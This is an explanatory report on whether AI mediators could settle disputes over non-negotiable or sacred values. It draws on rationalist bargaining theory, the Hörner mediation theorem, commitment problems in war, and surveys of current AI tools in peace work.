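# Limits of AI mediation when parties hold non-negotiable or sacred values

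## What a mediator does and why some disputes resist settlement

A mediator is a third party who helps settle a dispute but has no power to impose a result. Mediators work on divorces, strikes, boundary disputes and civil wars. They listen to each side, carry messages, suggest terms and help word the agreement. AI systems can now do parts of this work.

Even good mediators cannot settle some disputes, and a generous offer can make them worse. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie set aside the Black Hills of South Dakota for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there, and in 1877 Congress took the land. In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million in compensation, most of it interest. The tribes refused the money. Within weeks the Oglala Sioux went to court to stop the payment and recover the land, because accepting the money would mean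 agreeing to a sale. The fund has since grown to more than a billion dollars, and the tribes still refuse it.

Whether a highly capable AI mediator could settle a dispute like that one depends on why such disputes last. Some theorists of war hold that a settlement acceptable to everyone nearly always exists, and that the parties miss it because they bluff and misjudge each other. If so, a better mediator should find it. Others think the parties can often see the settlement but cannot trust each other to keep it. Psychologists who study moral conviction add that people treat some things as beyond price and find it offensive to bargain over them.

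### Mediator, arbitrator, adviser

*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee et al., 2026), a study of mediators' daily work and where AI agents might help, defines mediation as a voluntary and private process in which a neutral person helps the parties reach their own settlement. Because mediation is voluntary, a party can walk out at any time, so every term has to be one that it would rather accept than leave.

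An arbitrator, by contrast, makes a decision that binds parties who have accepted the arbitrator's authority. Two firms may agree in a contract that a tribunal will settle their disputes, and the loser must then pay even if it dislikes the result. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association opened an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone, and a human arbitrator reviews its work. A court can bind even someone who never agreed to take part. But while the Supreme Court could decide what the United States owed the Sioux, it could not make them want the money.

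In this report, an AI mediator is an AI system that acts as a mediator between all sides of a dispute. An AI that advises only one side is not a mediator, even when the subject is peace. Kirill Dmitriev, a special representative of the Russian president and one of Moscow's negotiators, gave a clear example of one-sided use on 27 November 2026. *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), from the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ, reports that he told journalists one can load data into a neural network, ask what a diplomatic agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and argue for it better. He did not name the model, and he added that people must always check the results. The article does not mention Ukraine. Ukrainian media linked his remarks to the draft peace agreement, including 24 Канал in *Переговорщик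 Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026).

Such an adviser may be very good without bringing agreement closer, because it improves one side's draft and the other side can improve its own the same way. It might still help, for instance by warning its user that Kyiv will never sign a given clause. But it has only one side's confidential information, and the other side has no reason to trust what it writes.

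### Why parties fail to agree

Every negotiation has a no-agreement outcome, which is what each party gets if they don't reach a deal. A tenant and a landlord who cannot agree about a deposit end up in small-claims court, and each has some idea of the fees, the lost days and the risk of losing. In a war, the no-agreement outcome is usually continued fighting. The outcome may be much worse for one party than for the other, and a party that expects to do well without a deal will ask for more before agreeing to one.

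The bargaining range, also called the zone of possible agreement, consists of the settlements that every party prefers to no agreement. Suppose a woman would sell her bicycle for anything above $200 and a student would pay up to $300. Any price in between leaves both better off than walking away. If the student has only $150, the range is empty and no mediator can find a price that both would accept. But a mediator can sometimes bring in something else to trade, such as the student painting her fence.

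Neither the woman nor the student knows the other's limit. Each has private information, meaning knowledge about its own strength or resolve that the other lacks. She says that another buyer is coming at five o'clock, which may be true. The student has heard that from sellers before and won't go above $190, so the bicycle goes unsold even though both would have accepted any price within a hundred-dollar range. Governments have the same motive to exaggerate their arsenals and the losses they are willing to bear, and political scientists have built formal models of war as bargaining on this idea.

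Candour does not solve a commitment problem, which arises when a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. For example, a daughter might be willing to give up her job to nurse her father if he left her the house. He sincerely promises to do so, but unless a court would enforce the promise, he can rewrite his will at any time before he dies. They both know this, so she keeps her job. The talks over Ukraine face this kind of problem. According to 24 Канал's summary of remarks by Jared Kushner, the American president's son-in-law, Russia fears a build-up of forces near its borders, while Ukraine insists on proper guarantees against a new attack. The usual remedy is a guarantor, a third party that can punish a breach or make one impossible. House buyers use one when they leave the purchase money with an escrow agent until the keys change hands.

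Some disputes resist settlement because the stake is indivisible, meaning that the parties cannot, or will not, divide it. A separating couple with one dog could take alternate weeks, or one could buy the other out. If either of them finds both arrangements unbearable, the dog is in practice indivisible. Territory is similar. A border can run through the middle of a city, as one did in Berlin and one still does in Nicosia. People who call their capital indivisible mean that they will not accept such a border.

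The last kind is the sacred value, also called a protected value by psychologists, which its holder refuses to trade for any material gain. For example, a developer offers to buy the plot in a small country graveyard where parents have buried their child. They refuse, and when he doubles the offer, they stop answering his letters. He has proposed what researchers call a taboo trade-off, an exchange of a sacred value for money or another ordinary good, and raising the sum only makes the insult worse. In experiments on sacred values, researchers classify participants as moral absolutists if they say they would not give up a value whatever the benefit. How many of them would refuse a real offer is disputed.

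Besides offering more money, the developer has two other options. A symbolic concession is a gesture with no material benefit, such as an apology or an act of recognition, that requires the giver to sacrifice something it holds sacred. A proud developer's public apology for sending surveyors among the graves might qualify. Reframing means describing a dispute or a value differently, so that settling no longer counts as giving the value up. If the grandparents are buried in the town cemetery, the parents might come to think of moving the child's grave there as bringing the family together, though they might also find the suggestion obscene.

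Real disputes combine these problems. The Sioux refused $106 million for the Black Hills, but many of their leaders backed Senator Bill Bradley's 1985 bill, which would have returned federal land in the hills and left private owners and Mount Rushmore alone. Congress never passed it. A mediator who knew only about the refusal would have wrongly concluded that the Sioux would not settle on any terms.

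### What an AI mediator might do

"Mediating" covers several jobs, and a system could be superb at one and useless at another.

- Collecting confidential statements: each party tells the mediator in private what it would not tell the other side, such as the least it would accept, and the mediator uses this without passing it on.
- Searching for settlements: the mediator looks through possible combinations of terms for one that lies inside the bargaining range.
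- Drafting text: the mediator writes wording that every party can sign and defend at home.
- Monitoring compliance: after the signing, the mediator checks whether each party does what it promised and tells the others.
- Enforcing terms: the third party makes a breach costly or impossible, which turns it into a guarantor as well as a mediator.
- Changing minds: the mediator talks with a party until it wants something different or sees the dispute in another light.

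A mediator drafting an agreement sometimes has to leave the wording vague. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025) describes how the negotiators of the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland needed "creative ambiguity", wording loose enough for all of them to live with. The paper came out of roundtables with mediators, officials and technology companies, held with the Alan Turing Institute and at Stanford. Its contributors also raise a difficulty about confidential statements. A human mediator sometimes moves talks forward by holding something back or telling only part of the truth, and people who tolerate this in a human may not tolerate it in a machine.

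Monitoring gets less attention than the signing ceremony, although Dialogue Action cites research that peace agreements last an average of only seven years before conflict resumes. Enforcement is an unusual task for a mediator, who by definition cannot impose a settlement. The parties can still choose their terms freely and then ask the mediator to hold them to the agreement, but that requires power over the parties, which intelligence alone does not provide.

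### AI in peace work in 2025 and 2026

Most AI in peace work today serves the mediator's own staff. The UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA) trains its political officers to use generative AI to analyze conflicts and prepare briefings. It also runs "digital dialogues", which it says let senior officials consult up to 1,000 people in real time. DPPA expanded them during 2025, according to its *MYA Annual Report 2025* (2026).

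*Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025), a survey of the field from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes how the UN used software in Libya and Yemen that processes thousands of written responses at once. Mediation teams can use it to compare opinion across languages, ethnic groups and genders, and to reach people in places too dangerous for pollsters. The responses come from the public, so a mediator can learn which terms might be popular, but the commanders who can stop the fighting may not care what the public thinks.

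Other tools come closer to helping mediators find settlements. One that Mathen and Sharma describe, Latent Issue Extraction, sorts long negotiation transcripts by topic and shows where the parties' opinions converge or diverge. Another, the Party Distances Tool, quantifies the ideological gap between the parties to map possible zones of agreement. Both help a mediator work through more text than they could otherwise manage. But a transcript contains only what the parties chose to say in front of each other, and they hide the limits that define the bargaining range.

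Forecasting is further along, but its output also falls short of what a mediator needs. ViEWS, a system from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, predicts deaths from political violence up to 36 months ahead. Mathen and Sharma report that its forecast of deaths in Ukraine for September 2025 rose from 252 in that year's May run to 465 in the June run. They grant that such figures may seem low for ongoing wars, and for Ukraine they were far too low. The system predicts where violence will occur better than how much there will be.

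General-purpose chatbots have improved as advisers from a poor start. IFIT (2026), the Institute for Integrated Transitions, tested six of them in 2025 and 2026 on the same three scenarios, drawn from its own work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. The average score rose from 26.7 out of 100 to 37.1, and the best chatbot in 2026, ChatGPT, scored 47.0. Only Gemini's score fell. The test measures the advice a chatbot gives to a single user, not how it would handle two hostile parties who both want it on their side.

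Practitioners mostly want AI to assist human mediators. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington held a workshop with the Doha Forum for more than 45 mediators and technology experts. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Mediation* reports the workshop's conclusion that AI should support work the mediator controls, such as translation, combining scattered information and monitoring an agreement after it is signed. The participants worried most about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. CMI, the Finnish peace organisation that Martti Ahtisaari founded, committed itself in March 2026 to using AI only where it demonstrably adds value to human-led peacemaking. CMI's *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking* adds that nobody should treat an AI's output as neutral or authoritative. "In conflict resolution, you need superior human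 intelligence," says Miloš Strugar, a UN senior mediation adviser who helped set up a course on AI for mediators, in OKFN's *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026).

These views come from people whose profession is at stake, and who formed them when models were weaker than today's. But Dialogue Action's contributors give a reason that would still apply to better models. A machine could collect enemies' accounts of a conflict faster than they could exchange them, but the exchange also gets them used to each other, and a settlement may depend on that. Speed can also do harm if it produces a proposal before leaders can persuade their own people to accept it.

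AI that works with all parties at once remains rare. Researchers have tested AI mediators that take input from every side, mostly with volunteers and on questions far milder than a war. In peace processes, shared tools are still largely proposals. Dialogue Action suggests that the two sides in Cyprus could consult a common database of some sixty years of negotiations, whose records are now too bulky to use easily, so that they at least stop arguing about what earlier talks agreed. It also imagines hostile parties building a forecasting tool together, with full access to the data on both sides, as an exercise in trust.

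Even these modest schemes raise the question of whose AI it is. Most large language models come from the United States and were trained mainly on English and Western text, and Dialogue Action expects some parties to prefer different models and distrust each other's. Garcia Ayala and colleagues point to a problem that even a perfectly neutral model would have. An agent that serves several parties must decide whose wishes come first, so it will go against at least one of them, and some parties may be acting in bad faith.

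## The view that a settlement exists and a better mediator can find it

### Why fighting leaves something to bargain over

The optimistic view starts from the observation that, whatever border a war ends with, the two governments could have drawn it beforehand and kept the soldiers, cities and money lost in the war. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they so often don't. Many political scientists thought it was enough to say that a government fights when it expects to gain more than it loses. Fearon replied that this explains why war can look attractive, but not why two governments that both expect losses from a war cannot find terms they would both prefer. Economists ask the same question about strikes and lawsuits.

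In the political scientist Robert Powell's notation, two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B does with probability 1 − p. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the value, so the winner gets 1 − d. On average, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Suppose a deal gives A a share x and B the rest. A prefers the deal to war if x is more than p(1 − d). B prefers it if 1 − x is more than (1 − p)(1 − d), which means x is less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The bargaining range lies between those two limits.

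Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the value. The expected value of war is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for B, or 0.80 in total. Avoiding war saves the other 0.20, which they can share, so any settlement that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is better than war for both.

The width of the range always equals d, however strong A is. Strength determines where the range lies, so a weak party gets poor terms, but there are still terms it would prefer to fighting. If fighting destroyed only a fiftieth of the value, the range would narrow to shares between 0.588 and 0.608, but a mediator could still look for a settlement within it.

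Fearon's result rests on three assumptions, none of which requires goodwill. First, there must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, leaders must not love gambling, meaning they like getting half the stake for certain at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Fearon thinks Hitler may have been an exception. Third, the stake must divide finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. Where it does not, the parties can usually add money or a second issue, as when President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. In principle, they could also draw lots.

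### How a secret can cause a war

If a range always exists, something must stop the parties from finding it. Suppose B may have secretly rearmed. A thinks there is a 75% chance that B is as weak as before, in which case A would win with probability 0.6, and a 25% chance that B has rearmed, in which case A would win with probability 0.4. B knows whether it has rearmed. A can make one demand, and B must accept it or fight.

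If A makes a cautious demand of 0.52, even a rearmed B accepts, because it expects only 0.48 from fighting. If A makes a greedy demand of 0.68, a weak B accepts, because it expects only 0.32 from fighting. A rearmed B fights, and A then expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The greedy demand therefore brings A an average of 0.75 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.59. That beats 0.52, so a rational A makes the greedy demand and accepts a one-in-four risk of war, even though both sides would prefer any share for A between 0.32 and 0.52 to that war. A would make the cautious demand only if it thought the chance that B had rearmed was above 44%.

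B could try to warn A. But a weak B would gain from giving the same warning, because if A believed it, B would keep 0.48 instead of 0.32. A knows this and ignores the warning. Fearon proves this for announcements that don't themselves change either side's payoffs. Unless A picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B tells it, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. Two states can also fight even if they agree exactly on who would win, because one of them does not know how much the other is willing to suffer.

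A state can make its warning believable by doing something a bluffing state would hesitate to do, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or making a public threat that its leaders could not drop without disgrace. But the signals that work best are often those that create a real danger of war, because a determined state fears war less than a bluffing one does, so clearing up the doubt can itself start the fighting.

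Fearon's main example is July 1914. On 18 July, the German foreign secretary, Jagow, cabled his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia, a warning Berlin had already discounted. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly he backed Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. He pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference, and the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

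A decade earlier, a secret about military strength had similar effects. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, so they offered no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. He knew more about the Russian forces in the region than the Russians knew about his, and he knew how much recent reforms had improved Japan's largely untested army. Most historians think Japan would have compromised. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and any evidence strong enough to convince them would also have helped them prepare.

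### What a mediator can do with secrets

Neither side in these cases could safely tell the other the truth, but each might have told a third party. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) worked out how much telling a third party can achieve, and their theorem is the best formal support for optimism about mediators.

Two players dispute something worth 1. Each is either strong or weak, and only the player itself knows which. In an example that fits the model's formulas, each player is strong with probability one half, and war destroys a fifth of the value. If two players of equal strength fight, each expects 0.40. If a strong player fights a weak one, the strong player expects 0.64 and the weak one 0.16.

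A strong player refuses an even split because it expects 0.52 from fighting. Its opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong, and fighting yields 0.64 against a weak opponent and 0.40 against a strong one. If the players exchange no information, the best they can do is fix a 64–36 division in advance, in favour of one of them. The other then fights whenever it is strong, which is half the time.

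Now suppose a mediator meets each player alone, and each tells it "strong" or "weak". The mediator then proposes a division by a rule that both players know beforehand. Each player accepts or refuses, and if either refuses, they go to war. The table shows the best rule for a mediator, the best rule for an arbitrator, and the best outcome in which the players honestly tell each other their strength at a peace conference.

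| Reports | Mediator | Arbitrator | Direct talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 64–36 in 69% of cases, 50–50 in 31% | 59.7–40.3 | 64–36 |
| Both strong | 50–50 in 43% of cases, otherwise war | 50–50 in 43% of cases, otherwise war | 50–50 in 18% of cases, otherwise war |
| Overall chance of war | 14.3% | 14.3% | 20.6% |

The mediator sometimes gives up on a settlement between two strong players, who then fight, although an even split would suit them both. This discourages weak players from claiming to be strong. If the mediator always settled such cases, a weak player would lose nothing by lying, since it would get the larger share against a weak opponent and half against a strong one. Under the rule in the table, a weak player that lies sometimes ends up in a war with a strong opponent, and its average result is 0.451, the same as when it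 tells the truth.

The mediator must also persuade a strong player to accept terms that it could refuse. A 64–36 proposal reveals to the strong player that its opponent is weak, but the player has no reason to fight, because fighting would also bring 0.64. The mediator proposes an even split to some unequal pairs and some pairs of strong players, in proportions that give a strong player who receives this offer a 5/12 chance of facing a weak opponent. Fighting is then worth 5/12 × 0.64 + 7/12 × 0.40 = 0.50, the same as the offer. A strong player that knew its opponent was weak would refuse the even split, so the mediator must keep it uncertain when making that offer.

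This uncertainty makes up for the mediator's inability to enforce a settlement. An arbitrator would award the strong player 59.7 against a weak one and enforce the award. A mediator cannot, because the strong player would see that its opponent was weak and fight for 64. So the mediator offers 64 in 69% of such cases and 50 in the other 31%, which averages 59.7. Both players expect the same payoff from the mediator as from the arbitrator, and war is equally rare. In direct talks, a strong player learns at once that its opponent is weak and insists on 64. That makes lying more tempting, and it can be discouraged only by letting more talks between strong players collapse.

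The percentages depend on two ratios, γ and λ. γ is what a strong player gains by fighting a weak opponent instead of taking half (0.64 − 0.50), divided by what it loses by fighting a strong one (0.50 − 0.40), which gives 1.4. λ is the odds that a player is strong, here 1 because the chance is one half. When λ lies between γ/2 and γ, the mediator settles a dispute between two strong players with probability (2λ − γ)/(λ(γ + 1 − λ)), here 43%. It proposes an even split to an unequal pair with probability (2λ − γ)/(γ(γ + 1 − λ)), here 31%.

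With these costs of war, a mediator beats direct talks only if the chance that a player is strong lies between about 41% and 58%. Below that range, direct talks do just as well. Above it, an even split always keeps the peace, because a strong player is too likely to face another strong player. A mediator helps over a wider range when war is more destructive. If fighting destroyed a quarter of the value, a mediator would beat direct talks whenever the chance was below about 44%, and above that an even split would again keep the peace.

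The theorem also assumes that the mediator favours neither side, has no information of its own and no money to offer, and aims only to make war as unlikely as possible. Above all, the mediator must be able to walk away when its rule requires it, even though it knows that a settlement is available. Hörner and colleagues report evidence that mediators and disputants recognise the value of being able to walk away. They argue that a mediator that always keeps looking for a deal may do no better than direct talks.

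Their result covers secrets about who would win. The political scientists Fey and Ramsay studied secrets about how costly each side would find a war, and found that a mediator who shuttles between the parties had no advantage over direct talks. This matters for sacred values because the hidden fact is often how much a party would endure for its cause. The model behind the first result also has only two players with one bit of information each, who know the odds exactly and keep to any settlement they accept. Economists have since tested the theorem in the laboratory, where they can see whether people really confide in such a mediator.

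Even in the model, no mediator that relies on what the players tell it, however intelligent, can push the chance of war below 14.3%. A mediator could get below that limit only by checking the players' reports. If it could see for itself how strong each player was, lying would be pointless, and it could settle every case.

### Why an AI might suit the role

In Hörner's model, the mediator needs only two conversations and learns one word from each. The mediator of a civil war may have to deal with dozens of armed groups, their foreign backers and the factions inside each group. An envoy can see only a few people in a week, and each will wonder what the envoy told the others. An AI mediator could talk to all of them on the same afternoon and go back to each as often as necessary. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a modest version in *Sketches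 of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, part of the series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. A system privately interviews between 3 and 300 people, maps where they agree, and proposes next steps. People accept the proposals or complain about them until the system finds a version with broad support.

An AI could also search more widely. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that splitting a single sum of money is a pure contest. Bargaining over several things at once, however, can leave everyone better off. Suppose two villages dispute a pasture and a spring. One values the pasture at 70 points out of 100 and the spring at 30, and the other has the opposite priorities. If they halve both, each gets 50 points. If each takes the one it prefers, each gets 70. People find that trade easily. But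 a peace agreement with twenty open issues and four possible solutions to each allows about 1.1 trillion packages, and no negotiating team can consider more than a handful. The Sioux leaders who preferred Senator Bradley's bill to the money were also choosing between packages.

80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests that an AI tool might simulate thousands of hours of negotiation and try out a vast number of agreements before proposing one. The organisation, which gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems, expects such tools to find beneficial deals that negotiators would otherwise miss. However, the search depends on the parties reporting their priorities accurately. A village that overstated how much it valued the spring might get some of the pasture as well, so the parties have the same reason to lie to the program as to each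 other.

The third advantage is that the parties can inspect a program. Hörner's mediator must follow its rule even when that means tossing a weighted coin to decide whether to walk out on two enemies it could reconcile. A human envoy, out of ambition or conscience, will be tempted to call another meeting instead, and once the parties expect that, the weak ones start to claim that they are strong. A program could follow the rule every time. Both sides could read the code beforehand, which would fill less than a page for the rule in the table, and a cryptographic protocol could show them that nobody had tampered with the coin toss. Secure hardware could also keep what they confide from the program's operator and delete it if the talks failed.

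That page would not contain the hard part, which is talking to a general for an hour and judging how strong he is. A large language model could do the talking, but the parties could not predict its behaviour by reading its code, because that behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read like a contract. Forethought writes that the kind of security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist today and that nobody can yet verify an AI's fairness to the standard required. It would start with low-stakes negotiations, such as one over the temperature of an office. A sensible design might let the language model hold the conversations and leave the final proposal to a short program that anyone can check.

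AI could also help in a way that the theorem does not cover. Analysts with the same facts can still disagree about who would win a war, because wars are complicated. Fearon finds such disagreements entirely plausible but sets them aside because they come from limited reasoning, which his theory excludes. They are the easiest kind for a clever and neutral analyst to resolve. If A thinks it would win with probability 0.6 and B thinks it would win with probability 0.7, A demands at least 0.48 of the whole and B at least 0.56. These demands add up to more than the whole, so no bargaining range seems to exist. A joint forecast that both trusted would restore that range.

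Facts that a party hides on purpose are harder to deal with. The LessWrong post *AI prediction services and risks of war* began from the hope that better prediction would prevent wars but came to doubt it. States want to avoid wars, but they also want better deals, which gives them a reason to make themselves unpredictable. The post adds that satellites made the physical world easier to watch, and that states may respond by finding new forms of secrecy. Forethought proposes an AI auditor, hired jointly by both sides, that would examine one side's confidential records, report only on questions agreed in advance, and then delete the data. Such an auditor could lift the 14.3% limit. Forethought thinks it would be harder to build than most of its other proposals, and a government would have to give the auditor access to its military files.

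### Proposals to make bargaining cheap

Several writers in 2025 and 2026 are optimistic for a different reason. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if everyone's rights are clear and bargaining costs little, people can settle many conflicts without a regulator. A factory can pay its neighbours to put up with its smoke, or they can pay it to stop. In practice they rarely do either, because finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them costs more than the damage from the smoke. Economists call these transaction costs. *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), a chapter by Peyman Shahidi and four co-authors for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that AI agents will cut them dramatically by searching, negotiating and making deals on people's behalf. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) applies the idea to artists and writers, whose personal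 agents would negotiate licences with AI companies for works that are now too small to be worth a lawyer's time.

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, goes furthest in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). Krier imagines that everyone has a digital advocate that represents their preferences and bargains with other people's advocates in a split second. A family with an asthmatic child would put a high price on diesel fumes, and a delivery company's agent would either pay it or send the truck another way. If a neighbour were in labour, everyone's agents would drop their prices to clear the road. A developer who wanted to put up an ugly building would have to find a price at which every homeowner would agree. Krier expects such bargaining to begin with thermostats and household chores and, as people come to trust it, to expand to city planning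 and "perhaps one day" to disputes between states.

Most of Krier's agents represent one person each, so they are advisers rather than mediators. But he adds something close to a mediator for when homeowners hold out for absurd sums. Each would privately enter the least they would accept, and the software would turn the entries into a single offer to the developer. Krier argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating, because all are paid the same price and an inflated entry could prevent the deal. That holds for most of the residents. But if the highest entry sets the common price, the resident who makes it can gain by raising it a little, and each may hope to be that resident. Forethought is more cautious about its own neutral mediator, which would hear both sides' secrets and look for deals that both would like. It concedes that, according to known impossibility theorems, a party will sometimes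 benefit from lying to such a mediator. Designers should aim to make lying rarely beneficial, or to make it hard for a party to know when it would be.

Making bargaining easier would help most where people don't bargain now because there are too many of them or the stakes are too small. But the governments that stumbled into war in 1914 already had ambassadors in each other's capitals and sent cables daily. In Fearon's model, states can communicate freely and still fight. So the case for AI mediation in grave disputes rests less on Coase's argument than on confidentiality, a wide search for settlements, and rules that the mediator cannot bend.

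Krier also recognizes that making negotiation easier does not ensure that parties keep their agreements. The delivery company pays the family its fee because a court would otherwise make it pay. He admits that a state that controls the courts can break its promises. His remedies are transparency and automated auditing, which make breaking a promise more politically damaging but do not prevent it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about firms that harm one another by automating. Even if negotiation cost nothing, each firm would still do better by automating, whatever the others did, so no agreement among them would hold, however quickly a mediator found it.

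## The view that disputes persist because promises cannot be enforced

Firms that harm one another by automating can be unable to keep an agreement even when they know everything about each other. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the same inability to keep agreements causes many wars. He accepts that governments bluff and misjudge each other, but thinks theorists of war focused so heavily on secrets that they misread the wars in which the two sides had little left to learn about each other.

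### Wars with nothing left to learn

Long wars are a problem for the theory that secrets cause wars. Battles reveal how strong each army is and how much each side will endure, so the two sides should eventually know enough to settle. If the theory is right, sides that keep fighting for ten years must still be hiding something important from each other. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of an insurgency the fighters usually understand each other's strength, tactics and resolve quite well. Wars between states are mostly short enough to fit the theory. The 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only six lasted five years or more. But of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

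The theory also implies that a government that knew exactly what its opponent wanted would always concede enough to prevent war. In the earlier example, where A would win with probability 0.6 and war destroys a fifth of the value, B can avoid war by conceding 0.48, which leaves it with 0.52 instead of the 0.32 it would expect from fighting. If A's chance of winning were 0.95, B would have to concede 0.76, but it would still keep 0.24 instead of 0.04. B always gains d by conceding what A expects from war, however large that is.

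Britain's behavior in 1939 does not fit this theory. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, was ready to believe that Hitler had only begun to expand eastwards, but warned against jumping to that conclusion. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, hoping that each would satisfy him. In March 1939, Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and the British became much surer of what he wanted. According to the theory, they should then have met his demands, but they decided they could not. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

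Hitler, however, may have been the one who lacked information. On 25 August 1939, he ordered an attack on Poland for the next day, then cancelled it within four hours after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. On the eve of the invasion, he still expected Britain and France to stay out. Powell concedes that Hitler would probably not have forced the crisis that year if he had known that Britain would stand firm. Powell argues that Hitler's uncertainty affected only the timing, because he attacked Britain in the summer of 1940, when its determination was no longer in doubt. But by then the two countries were already at war and Germany had beaten France, which weakens that evidence. Powell calls his conclusion a judgment about a counterfactual.

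### How a shift in power undoes a deal

Suppose A and B share the income from a territory, which is 1 per year. A war would permanently settle who owns the territory and permanently reduce its income by a fifth. A would win a war this year with probability 0.6. But A is building a new army, and from next year on it would win with probability 0.9. Both sides know all this.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.32 a year, as before. If it waits, A could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year from a war and will accept nothing less, so B can keep at most 0.28. Waiting would therefore leave B with at least 0.04 less in every later year, which gives it a reason to attack now.

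Both would do better with a fixed division of 0.60 a year for A and 0.40 for B, since A expects only 0.48 from fighting now and B expects 0.32. A would gladly promise this. But next year A could get 0.72 by threatening war, and nobody could stop it from demanding the difference. A's present leaders may be sincere, and B may believe them, but B cannot know who will govern A in ten years or what they will want. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, makes the general point that both states would like the stronger one to guarantee its future restraint, but both know that the guarantee would be worthless.

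A could try to pay B in advance, but the most it can hand over this year is this year's whole income, which is 1. Whether that is enough depends on B's patience, which economists measure by a discount factor δ, the value today of receiving 1 a year from now. An income of 1 every year is then worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. Fighting now is worth 0.32/(1 − δ) to B, and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.28δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ, B fights if 0.32 is more than 1 − 0.72δ, which means δ is more than 0.68/0.72, about 0.94. A less patient B takes the year's income and accepts a smaller share afterwards. Patience therefore makes war more likely here, although it usually helps people cooperate because they have more to lose from a quarrel.

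For very patient parties, the payment in advance hardly matters, and B simply compares two yearly shares. Fighting now brings (1 − p)(1 − d). If A's chance of winning rises by Δ, B can later keep at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). The first share is larger exactly when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is the increase in what A can expect from a war, and the right side is what peace saves. In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2, so a patient B attacks. If the shift were only 0.2, the left side would be 0.16, and the parties would settle because B could keep up to 0.36 per year once A had grown stronger, more than the 0.32 it could expect from war. The tipping point is a shift of 0.25. The condition does not depend on the original probability p, so a strong state that expects to weaken has the same reason to attack as a weak state that expects to become even weaker.

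Powell derives this from a broader condition that covers coups and other struggles in which someone can seize a lasting advantage by force. If no one can commit to future divisions, bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can secure by force rises from one period to the next by more than the total surplus from avoiding force.

### One mechanism behind several kinds of war

In the example, B starts a preventive war, attacking because it expects its position to get worse. Some writers fear that advanced AI will create such a situation. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk that a state will attack before a rival develops superintelligence. For that to happen, other governments would have to expect whoever got there first to gain a large and sudden advantage. If they expected to catch up within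 months, they would have less reason to attack.

A similar danger arises when whoever strikes first gains an advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. The prospect of future dealings does not make the promise more reliable, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

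Suppose that attacking first raises either side's chance of winning by 0.15, and that being attacked lowers it by as much. A can then expect 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 from striking first, and B can expect 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44. These total 1.04, so no division of the territory can satisfy both. Powell points out that this, too, is a shift in power. If A talks instead, B gets the chance to strike first, and A's probability of winning drops from 0.75 to 0.45. The shift is 0.3, as in the preventive war, and the condition for fighting is the same. A mediator who invites both armies' leaders to a conference asks each to take this risk.

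Some concessions also make the other side stronger. When Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland in 1938, Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications as well as the land. The Golan Heights had similar military value in 1967. In a model of Fearon's that Powell reworks, such concessions do not always lead to war. If each piece of land adds only a little strength, the side gaining land can keep demanding small pieces, and the other side gives way each time because it would gain nothing more by fighting over one of them.

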